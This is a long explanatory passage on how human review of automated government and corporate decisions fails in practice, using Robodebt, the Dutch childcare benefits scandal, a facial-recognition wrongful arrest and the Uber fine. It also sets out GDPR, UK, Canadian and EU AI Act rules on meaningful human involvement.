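In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. DHS could therefore expect the default to decide most cases, and it then made contact harder. Its staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some letters went to addresses that former recipients had left years before. People who logged on and confirmed their annual earnings were not warned that DHS would average the figure. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By DHS's count, 76% of the people who had been through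 the online system by 27 January 2017 had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404.

Anyone who wanted to object had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier. DHS's website had told people they needed to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since gone out of business.

Formal and effective authority separated at almost every step:

| Step | Formal authority | Effective authority |
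|---|---|---|
| Approving the scheme, March 2015 | A committee of Cabinet | Officials who drafted the proposal and left out averaging |
| Picking out a person | DHS | The data-matching rules |
| Establishing a debt | DHS | The averaging rule, unless the recipient could produce better evidence |
| Reviewing a debt | The Administrative Appeals Tribunal | The tribunal, for those who managed to appeal |
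| Continuing the scheme, 2017 to 2019 | Ministers | Ministers, and the officials who controlled the legal advice |

The Cabinet committee's authority was only formal, because ministers cannot reject a feature that nobody has shown them. In late 2014 DSS's lawyers had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 DHS officials acknowledged in a document sent to ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the document. By 3 March officials had prepared a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

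Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a DHS official, had intentionally misled DSS officers while the Cabinet submission was being prepared. The commission cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct and, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. That explains how a minister could sign without understanding, though the document he signed in February had mentioned the need for legislation.

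The tribunal could overturn individual debts but had almost no power over the rule behind them. Its members set aside a number of debts because income averaging alone could not prove them. DHS then obtained other evidence for those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. Decisions at this level were easier to disregard because the tribunal did not publish them.

The process before Robodebt protected people because it required officers to look for evidence. An officer without that duty would have applied the same averaging rule, only more slowly. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission, which called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm". But DHS also ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, in which staff relied on the same tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond.

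Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019, and in November that year the government stopped raising debts based solely on averages. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. A class action paid out roughly another $112 million in 2022. That settlement came before the Royal Commission found that officials had tried to mislead investigations, and the claimants' lawyers successfully appealed it. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, and people who choose an individual assessment can expect payments to begin in mid-2028. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 claimants have registered, which works out at an average of $3,800 each.

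### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which paid childcare benefits to parents, used a risk classification model to score applications for likely errors or fraud. Applications with high scores went to a civil servant for manual review. Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the reviewers received no information about why the model had scored an application highly. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

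The reviewer formally decided whether anything was wrong, but did not know what the suspicion was and so could not test it. The reviewer could only check the file for irregularities, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. Under the strict policy of the time, a small fault could oblige a parent to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

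A review of this kind tends to confirm the score, because a determined search through most families' paperwork will find some fault. A reviewer who found nothing would have had no way to tell whether the model was wrong or had picked up something the reviewer had missed. The model therefore had effective authority over who came under scrutiny. The reviewer's role was largely to find a mistake in the paperwork, and the all-or-nothing policy determined what that mistake would cost.

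Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, upheld the strict policy until October 2019. By the time the affair was fully known, the tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

The model doesn't account for all of this. The Dutch National Ombudsman's 2017 report *Geen powerplay maar fair play* concerned 232 families who lost their payments after human investigators began investigating a childminding agency. The harsh policy applied to families whether a person or the model had selected them.

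### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps was babysitting at her home in Tennessee on 14 July 2025 when officers arrested her for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* attributes the arrest entirely to an error by facial recognition software. But a sequence of people relied on the match, which suggests that they made more of the decisions than this account implies.

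The case began in West Fargo, a city with its own police department, with a fraud involving a fake ID. Given the photograph on the ID, Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of photographs collected from the internet, returned Lipps as a possible suspect with similar features. West Fargo police had the formal authority to pursue her but told MPR News (2026) that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone. They gave the result to police in neighbouring Fargo, who had asked for it for their own open cases.

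Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the report also covered surveillance images, according to IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error*. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) reports that a detective then compared Fargo's surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photo. The detective reportedly wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*.

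The detective's comparison mostly repeated the software's, though it may have felt like a second piece of evidence. The software had searched for a woman who looked like the suspect, so the woman it returned was likely to look like her. Suppose only one woman in a million resembles the thief closely enough to satisfy a detective. The United States has roughly 130 million adult women, so about 130 of them would pass. On likeness alone, the chance that any particular one was the thief would be less than 1%. The detective needed a different kind of evidence, such as where Lipps had been on the days of the thefts. Clearview's maker says that its results require independent corroboration.

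The Cass County State's Attorney's Office then sought a warrant. A judge signed it on 1 July, with nationwide extradition, and US Marshals made the arrest. The prosecutor and the judge each had formal authority to stop the case. CNN could not establish what other evidence tied Lipps to the crimes. If there was none, the prosecutor and the judge were relying on a detective's impression of a likeness, and the marshals were relying on the judge's signature. Formal authority increased at each step, but the people exercising it probably knew less about where the match had come from.

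A jail in Tennessee held Lipps for more than three months while she contested extradition. Fargo police say nobody told them until 5 December that she was in custody, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe*, an aggregator's summary of local coverage. She got out on 24 December and says a five-minute conversation with a detective was enough to secure her release.

The software identified her as a possible match, but West Fargo police had the same match and charged nobody. In practice, the Fargo detective had more authority than anyone else involved, since one phone call to Tennessee might have ended the matter.

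Afterwards, Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, acknowledged errors, including reliance on the neighbouring force's tool, which he said his own department would not have allowed. His successor, Travis Stefonowicz, said in a column carried by Fox News, *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*, that the warrant reflected a finding of probable cause by prosecutors and a judge. It did, but they based that finding at least partly on the department's own account. FindLaw expects the number of authorities involved to complicate any lawsuit. Stefonowicz also conceded to A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete", but left open the possibility of new charges. The case is one of more than a dozen in ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, so one city's careless detective does not fully explain these arrests.

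### Handovers between developer, vendor and user

Fargo's detectives misunderstood which images another organisation had searched. Similar misunderstandings can arise when a system passes from its builders to its users. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) identifies three points at which responsibility changes hands.

At the first handoff, a data team passes its material to the model's developers. It should also pass on records of where the data came from, assessments of bias, consent documents and a summary of the training data. No outside body checks that these are complete before the developers start work, and later testing cannot fully make up for gaps.

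At the second point, release, the developers must supply technical documentation, a declaration that the model conforms to the law, and a model card, which summarises its intended use and performance. Batzolis and colleagues consider this the most consequential of the three points, because the legal roles in the EU's AI Act take effect at release and anything missing from the documents stays missing for everyone further along.

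At the third point, the provider passes primary accountability to the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The deployer becomes responsible for human oversight, logging and telling users that they are dealing with AI. The provider still has to monitor the system and cooperate after incidents. The deployer's duties depend on choices that went into the model, but it usually cannot see them.

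Suppose the benefits agency's fraud model came through such a chain. The data team labelled a past claim "fraud" whenever an investigator had opened a file on it, even if the investigator proved nothing. If that definition doesn't reach the developers, they will build a model that predicts investigations and call it a fraud model. The vendor's documents will then report its accuracy against the same labels. An officer who sees a score of 0.82 will read it as an 82% chance of fraud, when it actually reflects how often investigators opened files on similar claims. Nobody has lied, but the officer who must supervise the system has no document that would reveal the mistake.

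More documentation from the agency would not supply the missing definition. Batzolis and colleagues sorted 33 provisions from the AI Act and two other governance frameworks by the stage at which they apply. Eleven concern data and model development, and ten of these shape decisions, such as which data to collect. The other 22 apply from the documentation stage onwards, and all of them require people to produce evidence, such as technical files, logs and incident reports. An organisation can therefore meet every later requirement without any outsider having checked its early choices. The researchers acknowledge that the sorting is their own interpretation, and it concerns large language models.

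Still, the pattern fits older systems. In Robodebt, employers had never needed to report when during the year a person earned the money, so the crucial information was already missing before the tax office passed its data to DHS. An annual total could be adequate for income tax, but not for DHS's use of it to determine what a person earned each fortnight.

### Missing records and ignored ones

Some of the failures in these cases left little or no written record. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone at DHS had thought about the legal grounds for the 10% penalty. Debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum, so recipients could not tell what to dispute. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* had to rely heavily on emails, briefs and other documents because direct evidence of what happened was so scarce. Dutch reviewers had a score but not the reasons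 for it. In the Lipps case, Vagle finds it unclear how much independent corroboration preceded the warrant.

Other failures happened despite good records. The 2014 legal advice on averaging was in DSS's files throughout. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the department first gave him only a newer, more favourable opinion. When pressed for the earlier advice, senior officials handed it over but falsely told him that DHS had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of them, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled him. Although he had the 2014 advice, the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was legal.

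Officials also kept unwelcome records from becoming final. In August 2018 a law firm sent DSS a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging employers' figures in this way. The department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it, and averaging continued for another 15 months. The government also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help repair the scheme, but never took delivery of the critical report it prepared.

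The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes separate recommendations for missing records and for records that don't reach the right people. For missing records, it proposes standards for documenting important decisions and discussions. Agencies would also have three months to finalise draft legal advice or record why they had not. To get existing records to the right people, it proposes attaching legal advice to the proposals that go to Cabinet ministers and publishing tribunal decisions that raise significant points of social security law.

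Neither kind of remedy would have helped Angela Lipps much. Records placing her in Tennessee during the frauds already existed, but the Fargo police did not ask her for them before the arrest.

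## When the law treats a system's output as the decision

Fargo's police could point to a prosecutor and a judge who had approved Angela Lipps's arrest. A person's approval also matters in data protection law, where many safeguards apply only if no person was really involved in a decision. If software alone stops a claimant's payment, she may have a right to learn how the software reached that decision and to have a person reconsider it. If an officer approved the suspension, the claimant may lose those rights, although she can still use the ordinary appeals. An organisation therefore benefits from being able to name a person who took part, and the easiest way to do that is to have someone approve everything.

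### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's own examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

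An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency has no contract with its claimants, and consent means little from someone who needs the money for rent, so in practice the agency needs a law.

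Most disputes are about the word "solely". In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities, then known as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". Zwenne (2022), a set of Dutch lecture slides, quotes a further passage, under which a decision isn't solely automated if a person reviews what is in effect a system's recommendation and takes other factors into account in the final decision. An officer who sees only a score can't meet this condition, because they have no other factors to take into account.

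Dutch advice on the website of the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house of parliament, distinguishes between choosing whom to examine and deciding what happens to them. If a public body has investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination, it needs no specific legislation to let software select cases for an official, who then judges whether there should be consequences. The body does need a specific legal basis if the software alone decides the consequences. An official who judges the selected cases must know how the selection works and how it affects the final decision. The reviewers in the childcare benefits scandal would not have met this requirement, because they had scores but no reasons for them.

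The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organisation whether or not anyone complains. It can also be read as a right that each person must invoke, but many people would not know to do so. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposed text, an organisation could decide by automated means alone even where a person could have made the decision.

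### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

Another way around Article 22 is to split the work between two organisations. One calculates a score and the other decides, so each can say it did not make an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to pay what they owe. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about her data, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because its customers chose whether to lend.

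The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if the bank alone were treated as making the decision. The applicant could not then have obtained an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would not have made a decision, or from the bank, because it had never seen the calculation.

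The bank had formal authority, but the Court attached legal duties to effective authority. The Court did not remove the bank's duties or set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Rijo describes a second ruling, in case C-203/22 of 27 February 2025, on what the person affected may then learn. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims a trade secret, it must submit the claim to the competent authority or a court rather than refuse to answer.

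### Three suspensions under one rule

Whether the benefits agency's suspensions fall under Article 22 depends on what happened to each file within the 24 hours.

If no officer opened the file, the software scored the claim and stopped the payment on its own, so the suspension is very likely solely automated. This holds even if an officer was free to object, because a chance to intervene that nobody used adds no human judgement to the decision.

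If an officer opened the file for 11 seconds and approved, the agency could show who approved and when, but it would have trouble showing that the review was more than a token one. For that, the officer would have needed to understand what the score meant and weigh something besides it, and 11 seconds is hardly enough time to read a claimant's address and income.

In a third case, the officer phones the claimant, checks her payslips and then lets the suspension go ahead. Article 22 doesn't apply, even if the officer is wrong.

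All three claimants receive the same letter, but whether the law treats each suspension as automated or as a human decision depends on what an officer did with that claimant's file. The agency therefore cannot account for all three suspensions by describing its overall process as one or the other.

SCHUFA adds less here than it may seem to, because the benefits agency both produces the score and stops the payment, so it cannot attribute the decision to another organisation. If an outside company calculated the scores on its own account, as a credit agency does, a claimant could argue that the company had made the decision. A court would have to extend the ruling from contracts to public benefits. The gap in protection would be much the same as in SCHUFA, though, since the benefits agency could not explain the company's calculation.

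A useful check on whether officers draw strongly on a score is to compare how often they object with the error rate the score implies. Suppose officers object to 4 in every 1,000 suspensions of claims that scored about 0.82. If the score is a calibrated probability that a claim is dishonest, about 180 of those 1,000 claims are honest. Officers won't find evidence for every honest claimant, and experiments are needed to learn how many errors reviewers catch, but 4 out of 180 is hard to reconcile with a real review. The agency would have to argue either that its score is much more accurate than the score implies or that its officers contribute something their decisions don't show.

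### The fine on Uber

The best-known penalty under Article 22 is a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber, which let scores take effect without human involvement. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced the fine on 21 August 2026. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It passed to the AP because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

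The AP's findings, in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, cover incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems deactivated accounts automatically in these situations:

| What the system detected | What happened to the account |
|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary deactivation |
| Low customer ratings | Temporary deactivation |
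| Persistently low customer ratings | Permanent deactivation |

Suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

Uber disputed part of this account. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation. It also said that it had never automated permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. In a statement to Just Auto, Uber said it had discontinued the policies years ago and pointed to human reviews and drivers' right to appeal.

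The two sides disagree about whether a person took part in permanent deactivations. Uber replied that temporary ones were usually brief, which doesn't dispute that software imposed them. The AP considered the lost income serious enough to matter and did not think a later review could fix the problem. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human being should have looked at these decisions first. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator, gives the legal reason as the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

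When an organisation lawfully automates a decision, Article 22 requires safeguards, including an appeal to a person. That appeal cannot also prove that a person made the original decision. The benefits agency would have the same problem if it relied on the claimant's appeal on day 12, although its officers, unlike Uber's reviewers of temporary suspensions, had 24 hours before the payment stopped.

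Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but this is misleading because the 126 covers a single year and leaves out everyone Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud. The AP has not published a total. It calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

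Uber has appealed, and the outcome is uncertain. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

Even if the fine is upheld, it will settle little about nominal reviewers, because the AP found no reviewer at all. The AP's draft guidance of March 2025 addresses them more fully, saying that a reviewer must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case warrants. An officer who may object in theory, but whose manager treats every objection as a delay, would lack that authority.

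A separate collective claim against Uber would test what counts as a decision. According to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimants argue that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer the ride to. Any one ride has little effect on a driver's income, so the outcome may depend largely on whether the court considers rides one by one or the driver's income as a whole.

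### The British rules since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A significant automated decision is now generally lawful in the UK if the organisation provides safeguards, whereas in the EU it is unlawful unless an exception covers it.

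Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A fraud score is profiling, so the more it settles the outcome, the harder it is for the benefits agency to claim that its officer was meaningfully involved. The words "in the taking of the decision" also count against an organisation whose only human involvement was in writing the rule or hearing the appeal.

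Article 22B keeps stricter conditions for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health. The agency would therefore have less freedom to automate a disability benefit than a housing benefit. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement is or isn't meaningful, so the test can change without a new Act.

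The new rules would not necessarily have saved Uber. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two systems, notes that British law now lets a company rely on its legitimate interests as a basis for automated decisions. But the company must still tell people about those decisions and give them a way to reach a human reviewer. (Public authorities cannot use legitimate interests as a basis for their official tasks, so this change does nothing for a benefits agency.)

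An advantage of the British approach is that, when automation is lawful and the safeguards are easy to provide, an organisation has less reason to pretend that a person made the decision. It can admit that software stopped the payment and offer a review. But the person affected loses the money first and must then know enough to ask for a human to review the decision.

An agency can still gain from having a nominal reviewer, because Article 22C doesn't apply where human involvement was meaningful. If it persuades a court that its officers were meaningfully involved, it owes claimants none of these specific safeguards, however much the score influenced the outcome.

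### The Tameside duty to inquire

Older public law may fill part of that gap. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that officials who rely on AI recommendations are subject to a duty from the 1976 British case *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*. The duty concerns what a public authority must find out before it exercises a power.

Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive ones. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils for them before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the council was behaving unreasonably and directed it to carry out the original plan.

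Lord Diplock, one of the judges in the case, considered whether the minister had asked himself the correct question and taken reasonable steps to obtain the information to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so he had not informed himself adequately.

Huq would apply the same reasoning to software. When an AI system materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much an authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. An obvious question for the benefits agency would be how fraud was defined in the training data. By asking it, the agency could discover that the score predicts investigations rather than fraud.

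This argument is attractive because it removes the agency's incentive to attribute the decision to a person. The agency benefits under data protection law from saying that its officer decided, but under *Tameside* a challenger can reply that the officer, or the agency on the officer's behalf, should have known how much weight the recommendation deserved.

The duty to make sufficient inquiries is limited because courts review it leniently. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court explained that what inquiries to make is mainly up to the authority. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. An agency that had read one competent test report might well meet that standard, even if a second inquiry would have exposed a problem with the system.

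Paul Craig, an administrative law scholar whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is sufficient and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate. If an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, it needs information about the system's reliability to decide rationally, and its decision can be unlawful without that information. Courts could adopt Huq's approach more easily because it requires no new threshold, though Craig's would give claimants a better chance, since they would not have to show that the agency's ignorance was irrational.

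### Canada's directive

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, sets conditions for federal departments according to how much harm a decision could do. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department cannot avoid the conditions just by having an official sign off on the system's output.

Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I covers brief, reversible effects, and level II covers moderate effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term. A system may decide alone at either level. Level III covers high impacts that are difficult to reverse, and level IV covers very high impacts that are irreversible. At these two levels, people must intervene at specific points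 in the process, and a human must make the final decision.

A department could reasonably place a suspended payment at level II, because it can restore the money later, or at level III, because a family that misses the rent may lose its home. Because the department fills in the questionnaire itself, it has an incentive to understate the impact, whereas under Article 22 the incentive is to overstate human involvement.

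At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. This rules out the 24-hour default, since a payment could not stop just because nobody had objected. The requirement does much less to prevent the 11-second approval, which would satisfy it on paper. The directive is an administrative policy, not a statute, so it binds departments mainly because they answer to the Treasury Board.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

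The EU's AI Act applies to the design of a system before anyone uses it on a particular case. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, and many systems for managing workers. A system can be on the list whether or not a person signs the final decision.

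The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

In the benefits agency's case, these two articles divide responsibility for the queue between the vendor and the agency. The vendor might supply a clear screen with reasons for each score and a prominent button for rejecting it. If the agency then gives each officer half an hour for 180 claims, the fault lies in how the agency has organised the work, and the relevant duty is in Article 26. Neither article sets a minimum time per case.

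Article 14 has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. Even if the rule had applied in North Dakota, a second detective comparing the same photographs might not have helped Angela Lipps.

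These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and deferred them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the high-risk list, including those for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, a claimant in the EU who challenges an automated suspension has to rely mainly on the GDPR and her country's administrative law.

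### What an organisation would have to prove

These rules call for different evidence, so an organisation can be well prepared for one of them and unable to answer under another.

| Rule | When it applies | Evidence the organisation would need |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A valid exception and working safeguards, or proof that someone with power to overrule weighed the case before the decision took effect |
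| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision, with profiling as a factor in the test | Notices to the people affected and a working route to a human reviewer, or proof of meaningful involvement in that decision |
| The *Tameside* duty, as Huq would apply it | A public authority's decision that AI materially influences | What the authority asked about the system's suitability and reliability, and what it learned |
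| Canada's directive | A federal administrative decision that a system makes or assists | The impact assessment and, at levels III and IV, proof that a person made the final decision |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a system on the high-risk list | Design documents and tests of the controls, plus the training, authority and support of the people overseeing it |

The AI Act evidence is mostly about the system, so an organisation can assemble it once and reuse it for thousands of cases. The Act's separate logging duties add some information about use. The evidence for meaningful involvement concerns one person's case on one day, and an organisation that didn't collect it at the time can rarely produce it later, because an officer who has since handled thousands of claims will not remember the 11 seconds they spent on one last spring.

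General policies are weak evidence that an officer considered a particular claim. A manual telling officers to consider every claim carefully shows what the agency wanted, and a training certificate shows that an officer attended a course. Better evidence would be what was on the screen, any document the officer opened besides the score, and the officer's stated reason for letting the suspension proceed. Figures for the whole office also help, particularly how often officers object and whether their objections change the outcome.

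The agency's existing file contains an approval and two timestamps 11 seconds apart. This would help the claimant more than the agency, because it shows how little time there was for a review. For a claim that nobody opened, the agency wouldn't have even an approval to point to, and it would have to find a law that authorises software to stop the payment on its own.

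## Handing a case back to a person

The law can require a person to take part in a decision, but that person may still be unable to catch a mistake. Suppose the benefits agency's system returns a doubtful claim to an officer. The officer has effective authority over the claim only if six conditions hold:

1. Notice: the officer knows that the claim is theirs to decide, and what will happen if they do nothing.
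2. Time: the officer can examine the claim before a decision takes effect.
3. Information: the officer can see the claimant's file and the reason the system returned it, as well as the score.
4. Competence: the officer could decide a claim of this kind without the system.
5. Power: the officer's decision changes what happens to the payment.
6. Freedom from penalty: disagreeing with the system doesn't cost the officer a bonus or a promotion.

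None of these makes up for the lack of another. An officer who has an hour to review a claim but no access to the claimant's payslips still can't tell whether the system is wrong.

Policies on oversight tend to cover only part of this list. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found seven that require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defined the word precisely, but they pointed to three components: the reviewer can overrule the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. These components do not include notice or time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, come closer to the full list by counting available time and clear responsibilities among the organisational factors behind effective oversight.

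### Mode confusion

Research on aircraft cockpits suggests that the condition of notice is harder to meet than it looks. In 1995 Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with automation, analysed mode errors. An operator makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode of a system while the system is in another. Autopilots have many modes and sometimes switch between them without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude. The pilot then has to notice the change on a display.

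An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. One likely explanation is that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that took the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent.

The same confusion can arise in a benefits office. Suppose an officer works through two queues on identical screens. In the approval queue, payment continues until the officer approves a suspension. In the objection queue, payment stops after 24 hours unless the officer objects. On Friday the officer leaves a doubtful claim undecided, planning to phone the claimant on Monday. By then the claimant is still being paid if her claim is in the approval queue, but her payments stopped on Saturday if it is in the objection queue.

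The risk is greater when rules change authority states automatically. Under Dynamic Authority Reversal, a class of claims could move from one queue to the other overnight because an accuracy margin crossed a threshold. The officer's screen should therefore show, for every claim, what will happen if nobody acts, and when. An email announcing the change is a poor substitute because the officer needs this information when deciding whether to wait.

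### Skills that fade

Even an officer who knows they are responsible for a claim may be out of practice at deciding claims. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary operation because the situation is abnormal, but the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge also noted that operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an officer who opens a returned claim has no such time to prepare.

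Green applies the argument to prediction. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one.

Recent evidence of fading skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The study covered 1,443 patients whom doctors examined without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of those examined before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of those examined afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

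Deferral could make the problem worse. If the system handles the easy claims, officers see only the ones that are hard for it, and new recruits never learn what an ordinary claim looks like. The agency could give officers a share of ordinary claims to decide from scratch. That would keep them in practice and provide the blind judgements the agency needs to tell whether people should take the work back.

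### Seconds per case

An agency can calculate the available time before a system goes live:

seconds per case = 3,600 × number of reviewers ÷ cases per hour

A reviewer who gets 200 cases an hour has at most 18 seconds for each, and less after breaks and phone calls.

The formula is more useful for working out how many reviewers an agency needs, given how long a proper review takes. If a review takes ten minutes, 200 cases an hour need 34 reviewers. A single reviewer can handle six cases an hour, so an agency with one reviewer could refer only 3% of its cases and could not keep a promise that a person properly checks every one.

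Averages also hide how much longer it takes to object than to approve. Suppose approval takes one click and an objection takes a five-minute note. At 18 seconds per case, one objection uses up the time for almost 17 others. Objecting then puts the officer at a disadvantage, even if every manager welcomes objections.

With a default in place, the automated system decides any case that officers don't have time to review. If an officer can properly review 42 claims in a seven-hour day and 50 arrive, the 24-hour rule suspends the other eight unread. Those eight never become a backlog that somebody must clear, so the agency could truthfully report that its queue is under control.

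### How often people follow a wrong output

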